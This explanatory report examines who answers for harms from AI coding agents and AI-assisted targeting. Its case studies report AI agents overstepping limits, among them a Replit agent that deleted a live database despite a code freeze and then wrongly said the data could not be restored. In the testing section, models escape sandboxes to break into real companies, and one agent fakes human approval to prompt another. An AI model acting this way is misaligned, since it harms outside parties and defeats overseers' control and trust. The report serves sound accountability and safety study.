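# Accountability for AI-generated code and AI-assisted military decisions

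## What does it mean to answer for an error, and who is in the chain?

Accountability for AI errors means determining who must explain, pay for, be punished for or put right the harm caused by an AI system's mistake. This report covers two fields. Software companies use coding agents, AI tools that plan and make changes to programs themselves instead of only suggesting text. Armed forces use decision-support systems, software that gathers, ranks or recommends options, such as possible targets, while a human formally decides. When data disappears or a strike hits the wrong building, the common answer in both fields is that a human reviewed the output. How good that answer is depends on what it means to answer for an error and who else contributed to it.

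### Five ways of answering for a harm

To answer for a harm can mean explaining it, taking moral blame for it, paying compensation, suffering punishment or correcting whatever caused it. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an essay on criminal law, uses the example of a damaged car to separate explanation from blame. A woman comes home to find her parked car badly dented, and a neighbour tells her that he drove into it. She would be wrong to blame him immediately, but he owes her an explanation, and she can hold it against him if he won't give one. Perhaps he swerved to miss a child, which justifies what he did. Perhaps his steering failed although he looked after the car, which excuses him. He had to answer in both cases, and his answer clears him. It would not clear him if he had swerved to miss a snail or had never had the steering checked. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of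 Agentic AI* (2026) applies the distinction to the people who put AI agents to work, who owe reasons first and face blame only if the reasons fail.

In a slightly different version of the story, each of the five kinds of answering can fall to a different party. A delivery van hits the parked car because its brakes have failed. The driver has to explain what happened, and his explanation clears him. The mechanic who signed off the brakes without looking at them is morally to blame. The delivery company, which employs the mechanic, pays for the repair. If a manager knew that the brakes were failing and sent the van out anyway, she is the one a prosecutor would consider charging. And if the brake part wears out too soon, only its manufacturer can redesign it, whatever a court decides about everyone else.

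The company in this story may have done nothing wrong, but the law sometimes makes people liable regardless of their moral responsibility (*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, 2021). The manufacturer's position is different again, because correcting a cause need not involve accusing anyone. Accident investigators are careful to keep the two separate. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that investigators of patient safety incidents should avoid the word "cause" because people hear blame in it. They think this worry is exaggerated. Having caused a harm is necessary for liability and for moral blame but never sufficient, so an investigator can trace causes without deciding who is liable or to blame.

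Porter and colleagues build on a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart that includes role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a job. A person whose job is to approve a machine's output has this kind of responsibility before anything goes wrong, but is not necessarily to blame afterwards. Porter and colleagues ask whether the role was clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer ordered both to check every change and to ship on Friday may face such a conflict through no fault of their own. Blame also requires that the person could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result.

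### From the model to the person who signs

Suppose an online shop uses an AI coding agent to clean up its database. The model developer is the company that trained the large language model behind the agent. The tool vendor built the agent on that model and chose which commands it may run without asking. The shop is the deploying organisation, which bought the agent and connected it to its live systems. An engineer there, the operator, tells the agent to remove abandoned orders. The agent writes a script that treats every order without recent activity as abandoned, including several thousand that customers have paid for and are still waiting on. A colleague acts as the reviewer, whose approval the shop requires before a change takes effect. He has thirty other changes to read that afternoon and approves the script, which deletes the paid orders along with the abandoned ones.

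Each party in the chain has something to explain. The reviewer approved a script he had barely read. The engineer never said what "abandoned" meant. The shop gave a new tool access to live records and gave one man thirty-one changes to check. The vendor could have made the agent stop before any deletion. The model developer had never heard of this shop, but it may have known that its model tends to guess when instructions are vague.

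The chain has the same links in an air force. A model developer trains a model that reads images and text. A defence contractor, the tool vendor, builds it into a decision-support system that ranks buildings as possible targets. The air force loads the system with its own records, one of which still lists a building as an arms depot, although it became a clinic two years ago. An analyst, the operator, asks for depots in one district and passes on the top result, which is the clinic. A commander, the reviewer, approves the strike. The model and the contractor's software may have worked as designed. The commander has to explain what she checked, the analyst why he trusted the record, and the air force why nobody had updated it. Both examples are invented. Real failures, such as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, are harder to reconstruct.

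The five-link chain is also a simplification. Whoever supplied the stale record had a part in the strike, and *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker) lists data providers and hosting suppliers alongside those who build and use AI. Sources also define "deployer" differently. The EU's AI Act uses the term for the organisation that uses a system, while *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the company in the middle that adapts the model for a particular purpose, which here is the tool vendor.

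Reed and colleagues add an account of what each party in the chain knows. The model developer knows the model's limits and typical failures but not how people will use it. The company in the middle adapts the model for the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. The user understands the job but may not know about failures found further up the chain, because suppliers keep such knowledge confidential. Some risks belong to no single supplier and appear only when the parts work together. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and hold the others responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm.

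Scholars call this the problem of many hands. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how a modular product can diffuse responsibility, because each supplier takes charge of its own component and may ignore harm elsewhere. The paper also notes that researchers have documented rather few of the relationships between these companies, so its account rests more on theory than on observed supply chains. Some philosophers go further and suspect that there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no human can fairly be blamed.

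### When the system acts and when a person does

In the shop, a person approved the agent's script, so the loss was an assisted error, one in which a human acts on the machine's output. If the vendor's settings had let the agent run the deletion as soon as it had written it, the error would have been automated, with nobody between the system's output and the harm. A single permission setting can therefore determine whether an error is assisted or automated. In war, a ranked list of targets can lead to an assisted error, while an air-defence gun that fires by itself at whatever its sensors classify as a missile can cause an automated one.

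In principle, advice from a machine doesn't change who is responsible, because a human still decides. Reed and colleagues accept this, but they see a clear risk that people will rubber-stamp what the system suggests instead of judging for themselves, and they expect the organisation to prevent that through training and procedure. AI agents that act alone raise a different problem, because they work out how to reach the goal a user sets, and the user may be unable to foresee what they will do. English courts seem likely to look beyond the user to the developer. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to find its developer liable for what it does on its own, though much depends on how closely someone supervised it or should have done.

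An approval therefore matters legally even when it has no practical effect, because it turns what would have been an automated error into an assisted one and draws attention to the person who gave it. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for the nearest human operator, who is often the easiest person to sue but often not the most culpable.

### The ladder of fault

How much a person has to answer for also depends on their state of mind. The usual scale runs from no fault to deliberate harm. The table applies that scale to the reviewer who approved the deletion script.

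| Rung | What has to be true | How the reviewer would get there | Where it usually applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The harm happened; care makes no difference | Liable even after checking every line | Civil claims over defective products; some minor offences |
| Negligence | The person took less care than a reasonable person would | Skims a script that a careful engineer would have read | Most civil claims for accidental harm |
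| Gross negligence | The person fell far below that standard, perhaps without seeing the danger | Approves the script unopened | Some crimes |
| Recklessness | The person saw a serious, unjustified risk and went ahead | Notices that the script may touch paid orders and approves it anyway | Many crimes |
| Knowledge | The person was practically certain of the result | Understands that the paid orders will go | Crimes, often graver ones |
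| Intent | The person wanted the result | Approves the script in order to wreck the shop's records | Crimes, often the gravest |

Civil law, which settles claims between parties, mostly deals with the lower levels of fault. According to Porter and colleagues, a claimant in negligence must show that the other side owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Criminal law usually requires more. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, requires at least recklessness when a statute does not specify a state of mind. Even where it allows negligence, it requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, which is a higher standard than in civil law. A reckless person consciously disregards a risk, while a negligent person fails to notice one they should have noticed.

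Awkwardly, trusting an AI can therefore reduce a person's culpability, often below the level that criminal law punishes. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe that it is not. Suppose the reviewer read in the agent's summary that the script touched only abandoned orders, and believed it. Then he did not know of the danger, and he probably did not consciously disregard it either. The remaining question is whether he was careless to believe the summary.

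Duff gives two reasons why criminal law usually requires fault. Punishment is a burden that the state imposes by force, so people should have a fair chance to avoid it. A conviction also condemns the person, which is unjust if they were not at fault. In English law, however, a person can commit a water pollution offence without knowing, or having any reason to know, that polluting matter was getting into the water. Duff considers such convictions unjust, but he is more sympathetic to a middle course. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, once the prosecution has proved that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, the shopkeeper must prove that she took all reasonable precautions. She therefore has to explain what she did, but is not punished if she was blameless. A similar rule could apply to organisations that deploy AI, which hold most of the evidence about how they used it.

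### Employers, and why software is not an employee

The delivery company paid for its mechanic's carelessness under the doctrine of vicarious liability, by which an employer answers for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. The law does not treat a coding agent as an employee in this way. Porter and colleagues observe that no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons, unlike companies, which can own property, owe duties and defend a lawsuit. The agent therefore cannot be sued or commit a legal wrong, which leaves no wrong for an employer to answer for. Lavy, Munden and colleagues take this view of English law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement of 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), they add that an employer can still be vicariously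 liable for a person's negligent misuse of AI.

The shop may therefore have to pay for its reviewer's carelessness but not, under this doctrine, for the agent's mistake. It would have been liable for a human clerk who carelessly deleted the same orders, so replacing an employee with software can reduce an employer's liability. If everyone at the shop took proper care and the agent failed unforeseeably, a victim suing in negligence may have no one to claim from.

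DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* examines software under the American law on when one person's acts bind another. She treats a program as its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine, so the user cannot disown it. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was pursuing his own business, but that exception doesn't apply to a malfunctioning program, because a program has no separate interests to pursue. Reed and colleagues note, however, that liability for a failed tool still depends on whether the user could foresee the failure and what precautions the user took, and autonomous systems make failures hard to foresee.

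Some duties do not depend on the user's fault. A hospital trust in England owes its patients a duty of care that it cannot hand to a supplier. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that if an outside company's diagnostic tool is defective and a patient is harmed, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the company. It would have to compensate the patient and could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

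Lawmakers could change the underlying rule. DeMott mentions that maritime law already makes ships themselves liable in some cases, and HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* notes that a Law Commission paper has raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems. But an AI system with legal personality and no money could not compensate anyone, so someone would still have to fund or insure it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think the comparison with human staff is itself misleading. They argue that an AI agent is software, and that engineers do better to limit what it can access than to govern it by incentives and penalties meant for people. An agent without permission to delete live orders could not have emptied the shop's database, even if it had misread its instructions.

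### Why compare code with airstrikes

AI-generated code and AI-assisted airstrikes carry unequal stakes, but both rely on a human in the loop, meaning that a machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it. This safeguard is weak in both fields when the machine outpaces the reviewer. A coding agent can write changes faster than a colleague can read them, and a decision-support system can rank buildings faster than an analyst can investigate any of them. Evidence from one field about how much approval is worth under that pressure is relevant to the other.

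The remedies differ. Most coding failures cost money and injure nobody. English law generally gives no claim for purely economic harm unless one party has assumed a special responsibility to the other, usually by contract, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*. The shop has such a contract with its vendor, and what it recovers will depend largely on the terms. The patients in the clinic have no contract with anyone in the chain. Civil courts ordinarily compensate death and injury more readily than lost money, but the party that harmed these patients is a state at war. They have to seek accountability through the law of war, military discipline, criminal courts that look for fault higher in the chain, and any claims that state allows against itself.

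## What happened when coding agents broke things?

Real failures of coding agents are harder to trace than the hypothetical one at the online shop, because companies seldom publish who permitted what. There is enough public information about three incidents from 2025 and 2026 to try to trace them. A cost-tracking tool at Amazon went down after engineers assigned an agent to work on it, an agent sold by Replit deleted a customer's live database, and models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other companies' systems.

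### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. The outage mainly affected China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, attributed it to Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which summarises the newspaper's report, engineers had given Kiro some changes to make, and it determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran.

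Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It stressed that the event was limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and led to no customer inquiries. It called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration. It neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything, but it flatly denied the newspaper's claim that a second such outage had hit AWS. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The newspaper's sources are anonymous. Amazon has the logs, but it also has a commercial interest in defending Kiro, and its statement gives only the conclusion of its internal review.

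The two accounts largely agree about permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, but that the staff member involved had "broader permissions than expected". Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a second-hand account of the same report, adds that significant changes normally needed approval from several people. Kiro had inherited the engineer's permissions, which were so broad that the approval requirement was never triggered.

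A coding agent can make a change alone despite a two-person rule because software usually enforces the rule by checking accounts. When someone asks to change a live system, an access-control program looks up the role attached to that person's account. An ordinary role can only propose the change, which then waits for a second person's approval. A broader role, such as one kept for emergencies, can make the change directly. A coding agent often has no account of its own and works through an engineer's login. If the engineer has a broader role, the program lets the agent make changes, including deletions, without anyone overriding the two-person rule, because the rule doesn't apply to that role.

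A role that can delete a live environment may have been tolerable while only the engineer used it. A person will probably ask a colleague before deleting one, even if no software requires it. An agent with the same login can delete the environment within seconds of generating the plan, and nothing guarantees that it will pause first.

Kiro's request for authorisation would not have satisfied the rule requiring approval from at least two people, because it goes only to the operator. It is not public whether the engineer approved the request or had switched it off. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits better with the request having been switched off.

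The harm was slight, and Amazon mentioned no refund in its statement. Amazon blamed a "user", meaning one of its own employees, but it responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. That remedy suggests the problem went beyond one careless engineer, who could have been retrained. Amazon's leaders had also set a goal that 80 percent of their engineers use AI coding tools every week, and tracked how many did. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", and foreseeability would matter in a negligence claim.

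A second dispute followed in March 2026 over Amazon's shopping website. The Financial Times linked several outages there to AI-written code, and press reports claimed that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that the sign-off claim was false and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Its denial is compatible with the peer review it had announced in February, because that review covered access to live systems at AWS, whether or not anyone used AI, while the March incidents concerned the retail business.

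Amazon conceded that one of the March incidents involved an AI tool. The tool had drawn wrong advice from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed it. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and again spoke of user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far. That description is hard to accept as it stands, because this was an assisted error and the tool's advice was one of its causes. The outdated wiki was another cause, much like the air force's outdated record of the clinic, and keeping it current was the organisation's job.

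### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent writes and runs code based on a user's description of the software they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application and posting about his progress on X. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without his permission, but the agent ran a command that emptied his live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and roughly as many companies. The agent also produced a message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it using the restore function.

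Amazon had built its two-person rule into software, but the rule did not cover the engineer's role. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction he had typed to the agent. Nothing in Replit's system enforced it, and the agent could reach the live data while it was still developing the application. Lemkin had not given his approval, and he had no way to make the system require it. Desai and Riedl's advice to limit what an agent can access fits this case closely.

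Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and did not blame the customer. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an unfinished program could no longer access real records. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss changes without making any. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. A refund covers only what a customer paid for the tool, which can be far less than the customer lost, and vendors' standard terms usually promise nothing more. In this case the loss was small because the data was restored.

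Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply match on the main facts. The agent's explanation is less reliable. When Lemkin asked what had happened, it said it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated the word. A language model asked to explain its conduct will generate a plausible account, which may not be accurate, and this one had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

### Break-ins during safety tests

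Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developers switch off safeguards that normally block such attacks, to measure the model's full ability. This is safe only if the model can't reach real machines. During these tests the model developer is also the deploying organisation and the operator, so no customer shares responsibility for any damage.

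*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four occasions when the company's Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them, and nobody had specified which systems they were allowed to attack. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that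 the target was real. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic changed its explanation over six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first report, traced the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular. Anthropic then judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been wrongly told that everything around them was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was itself at fault. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original record, editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real did little to change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company also regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims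 about what Claude believed.

Anthropic now describes the models' conduct as biased reasoning and "recklessness", meaning a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Legal recklessness would require someone at Anthropic to have seen the danger of real break-ins. The company's July report suggests a lesser degree of fault. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection, although either could have found it by checking the internet paths before the tests or watching the logs during them.

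OpenAI's case was larger, and people there had more warning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Unlike Anthropic's partner, OpenAI had blocked direct internet access. Agents stuck on the hard tasks exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet and searched for the answers. The search led them to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and they broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

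Nobody at OpenAI had approved an attack on another company, but several people had a chance to prevent it. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent had gained forbidden internet access and was using a message board that agents had improvised. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff investigated and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. An outage on 4 July led to repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company later estimated that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

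One agent paused after noting in its reasoning that its instructions did not cover harm to real outside systems. A second agent then imitated human approval by posting "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It had no authority to approve the action, but the first agent recorded that authorisation had arrived and went ahead. Other agents read similar messages and declined to take part. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about which people can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

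### What the affected companies received

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. It had to contain the attack and reconstruct more than 17,000 of the agents' actions before it knew whose agents they were. In return, OpenAI mostly offered explanation and repair. OpenAI (2026) promised to help with the forensic investigation, to give Hugging Face access to a programme that lets selected defenders use its models for security work, and to notify the owners of other affected services. The models had used four accounts on four such services, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that a customer of the cloud platform Modal was among those affected.

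Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that, instead of suing, he publicly demanded a complete record of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers and engineers to build better defences. The computing power would have benefited the whole field, so it was not really a claim for Hugging Face's own losses. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. OpenAI published its long technical report a month later, but neither that month's public account nor its first statement mentions a payment to anyone.

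Anthropic's July report likewise describes notifying the three organisations then known to be affected and working with those it could reach to repair the damage, without mentioning money. The two it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, so without Anthropic's search they might never have considered a claim. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to correcting the causes but does not admit liability for the results.

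On 29 September a public-interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the group's central claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", citing the decision to disable safeguards and set the agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. That would put a high degree of fault on the people at OpenAI. The on-call advice of 27 June may help the group's case, since it shows that staff knew the agents were misbehaving. It doesn't show that anyone expected them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI maintains that no human directed them to. The company calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026,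 *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Under a California law signed in 2025, however, it can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He likens the company's conduct to a public nuisance, a legal wrong against the community at large (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). He wants a court to order changes in its practices and impose financial penalties. He also called the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's disclosures support that, but a widespread problem doesn't excuse a company that failed to take reasonable care. LASST is asking for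 an injunction, and penalties ordinarily go to the state, so OpenAI could lose both cases without Hugging Face receiving anything.

### Is "user error, not AI error" a real distinction?

Amazon's defence is that another tool or a person with the same misconfigured role could have caused the same outage as Kiro. This is true, and it matters for repair, since a better model would not have corrected the role. But Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error and didn't. It also matters how likely Kiro and a person each were to delete the environment, and Amazon has published nothing on that. It could find out by giving Kiro the same task and role a few hundred times in a copy of the system and comparing the results with what its engineers do.

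The testing incidents come closer to such a comparison. Anthropic rebuilt part of its own incident as a simulation and ran different models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The set-up was the same, so the difference came from the models. OpenAI varied the set-up instead, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic warns that simulations may not predict real conduct well, but these gaps are large. Both the model and the conditions it runs in affect how often harm occurs, so a mistake in the permissions doesn't rule out a fault in the AI.

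Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, rather than leaving a connection open by mistake, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Some of what looks like AI error may have begun as a failure of human review during training. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which models could complete only by cheating or which rewarded them for it, contributed to its incidents. Automated monitors had flagged some of these tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic found no single root cause, so the link between the tasks and the incidents remains a hypothesis.

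Amazon assigned the role, designed the default settings, encouraged engineers to use the tool and decided which changes needed a second approval. It is therefore responsible for the result, whether that is called user error or AI error. The phrase "user error" draws attention to the engineer who held the role and away from whoever assigned it, a pattern that Madeleine Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Amazon's wording, "broader permissions than expected", suggests that the engineer's access surprised the people who were supposed to control it. The defence would be stronger if the engineer had obtained the role by deceiving a colleague or had knowingly bypassed a control, but Amazon has alleged neither.

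The distinction matters more when the vendor and the user are different companies, as when Amazon sells Kiro to outside customers. An AWS spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, said that users need to configure which actions Kiro can take. If a customer gave Kiro an overly broad role and lost a live database, Amazon would start its defence with that statement, and the loss would be the customer's rather than Amazon's own.

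## What do tool contracts and project rules say about AI-written code?

A customer that lost a live database to a coding agent would first have to look at the contract it accepted at signup. Vendors write these contracts, most of which specify who bears the loss. Each firm or open-source project has separate rules for who must check the code and what record of the check to keep.

### Users own the code and bear the risk

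*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Replit and the general assistants of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two researchers separately read the documents as they stood in February 2026 and sorted the clauses by subject: who owns the code, who is responsible for it, what happens to users' data, and whether the wording covers software that acts on a user's behalf. The study doesn't cover Kiro, Amazon's newer tool, because its only Amazon document is a 2023 service level agreement for CodeWhisperer.

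All nine providers give users rights in the output and make them responsible for its correctness. Under OpenAI's terms, users "own the Output" and "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". Anthropic's consumer terms put all use at the user's own risk. The duty to check is the same whether an engineer accepts one suggested line or lets an agent rewrite forty files overnight. Treude thinks this allocation of responsibility made sense when the tools were a sophisticated autocomplete and a person read each suggestion, but fits poorly once agents plan and carry out changes themselves.

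Vendors can reasonably argue that the customer should be responsible, since the customer decides whether to run the code on live data. But Reed and colleagues pointed out that the customer often lacks the model developer's knowledge of typical failures.

More recent terms allocate responsibility in the same way. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines 18 policy documents from seven providers, including the terms that Cursor updated on 13 August 2026. Clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms makes users responsible for evaluating suggestions and for all the risks of using them. Under clause 1.7, a user who turns on a feature that runs code without manual review accepts the risk of "system outages, software defects, data loss, and security vulnerabilities" and must maintain safeguards, testing and monitoring. No other clause in the 18 documents names autonomous execution. If the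 online shop had let such a feature run its deletion script, clause 1.7 would have covered the loss almost exactly and assigned the risk to the shop rather than the vendor.

GitHub's terms of April 2026 require individual users to review, test and validate any output before using it. Farrag and Saber searched three documents that apply to GitHub's large business customers and found no such express duty, even though these customers are the most likely to run many agents at once. They may still have to check the output, because the general law can require care whether or not a contract mentions it, and Farrag and Saber did not search further Microsoft terms that GitHub's documents refer to.

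GitHub also sells an agent that writes code and proposes changes under its own name, but the AI section of GitHub's general terms doesn't use the word "agent". The closest rule covers machine accounts, which a person sets up for software to use. Under that rule, the account's owner remains ultimately responsible for what the machine does.

### Copyright claims, defects and liability caps

Vendors promise more protection against copyright claims than against bugs. The copyright protection is usually an indemnity, a promise to cover someone's losses if a third party makes a claim against them. OpenAI indemnifies enterprise customers against claims that output infringes another party's intellectual property. Treude notes that a customer loses this protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filters and safety features. OpenAI's beta services have no indemnity. Vendors make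 no matching promise for code that doesn't work. Anthropic supplies its service "as is", and Replit accepts no liability for the accuracy of content on its service.

The agent deleted the shop's own orders, so the shop's main loss is not a third party's claim and a vendor's indemnity would not cover it. If the agent had instead copied a competitor's protected code, a shop with an indemnity could have passed the competitor's claim to its vendor.

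The difference has a practical basis. A vendor can lower the copyright risk for every customer at once by choosing its training data and blocking output that matches known code, while no customer could compare a script with everything in that training data. The harm from a bug depends much more on the customer, since a faulty deletion script that is harmless on a test machine does a great deal of damage on a live database. That explains why a vendor would refuse unlimited liability for defects, but not why it should bear almost none, particularly when the agent itself chose to run the script.

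Some contracts instead require users to indemnify the vendor. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers through their use of the platform. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, requires the same for claims about users' inputs and outputs, while Cursor's indemnity covers unauthorised use, breaches of the law and content that users submit. If shoppers whose orders had vanished sued the tool vendor instead of the shop, the vendor could use a clause like Replit's to recover its losses from the shop.

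A customer with a valid claim may then face a liability cap, which limits the total the vendor pays. Anthropic's consumer terms set the cap at the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. Suppose the shop had subscribed to an agent on similar terms at $20 a month for six months, and the deleted orders were worth $80,000. It could recover at most $120, even if the vendor was plainly at fault. After one month, the limit would have been $100. Under a negotiated contract costing $60,000 a year, with a cap of one year's fees, the shop could recover $60,000 and would bear the other $20,000. A cap has no effect on losses smaller than the cap, and courts do not enforce every cap.

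Engineers may never have considered their obligation to verify AI output. According to Treude, it seldom appears in the product itself, and many engineers see the terms only when they create an account.

### One change, from issue to deployment

The contracts leave it to the customer to check the code, so after a failure someone will want to know whether anybody did. Farrag and Saber compared the terms with the product documentation for four coding agents. For nine steps of a software change, they recorded who may act, who must check and what evidence remains.

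Suppose the shop wants its discount codes to expire at midnight. An engineer writes an issue, which is a request for a change, and assigns it to GitHub Copilot's agent. The agent opens a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code untouched, and saves its edits there as a commit. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the edits to the main code. A reviewer approves it, someone merges it, and the shop deploys the change to its live site. The table is based on the records that GitHub's documentation describes.

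| Event | Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue assigned | The assignment | Who gave the agent the job | Whether the instructions were clear |
| Branch and commit | A signed commit with the agent as author, the engineer as co-author and a link to the session log | Which agent made the edits, and for whom | Whether the engineer read them |
| Pull request | The proposal itself | What the agent wanted to change | Whether the change is correct |
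| Review and approval | An entry in the audit log, kept for 180 days | That an account submitted a review | What the reviewer looked at |
| Merge | A merge event | That the change entered the main code | Whether anyone understood it |
| Deployment | An approval, if the shop has set up that step | That a named person allowed the release | What that person knew about the change |

The review matters most because it is the step at which a human is supposed to catch the error. Anyone who opens the pull request on GitHub can see which colleagues approved it, but according to Farrag and Saber, GitHub's audit log does not distinguish an approval from a comment. Neither place shows what the reviewer checked. In all the documentation for the four agents, Farrag and Saber found no record that anyone had done the verification that the terms require. When other readers retested eight of the study's claims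 that the documentation lacked something, they refuted five, but the claim about verification held up in further readings of the same pages.

Farrag and Saber cite a manual inspection of 717 pull requests written by AI agents. Only 15.4 percent of the merged ones showed explicit involvement by a reviewer, and 5.5 percent showed no visible interaction at all. A reviewer can read a change carefully and leave no trace, so these figures cover only the review that was recorded.

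GitHub enforces some separation of roles. Copilot's agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and if the customer requires approvals, the engineer who assigned the job cannot supply one. But the customer probably has to turn that requirement on. Farrag and Saber identified 15 controls across the four agents and GitHub that block work until a check takes place. Customers can turn off, leave off or bypass 13 of them. Amazon's two-person rule was similarly bypassed in the Kiro outage, through a role with broad permissions.

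The name on a record can also mislead readers about who wrote it. Copilot's commits name the agent as author, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, posts its replies to reviewers under the engineer's account, and only a label in the text shows that software wrote them. Engineers can turn off the line that credits Claude Code in a commit.

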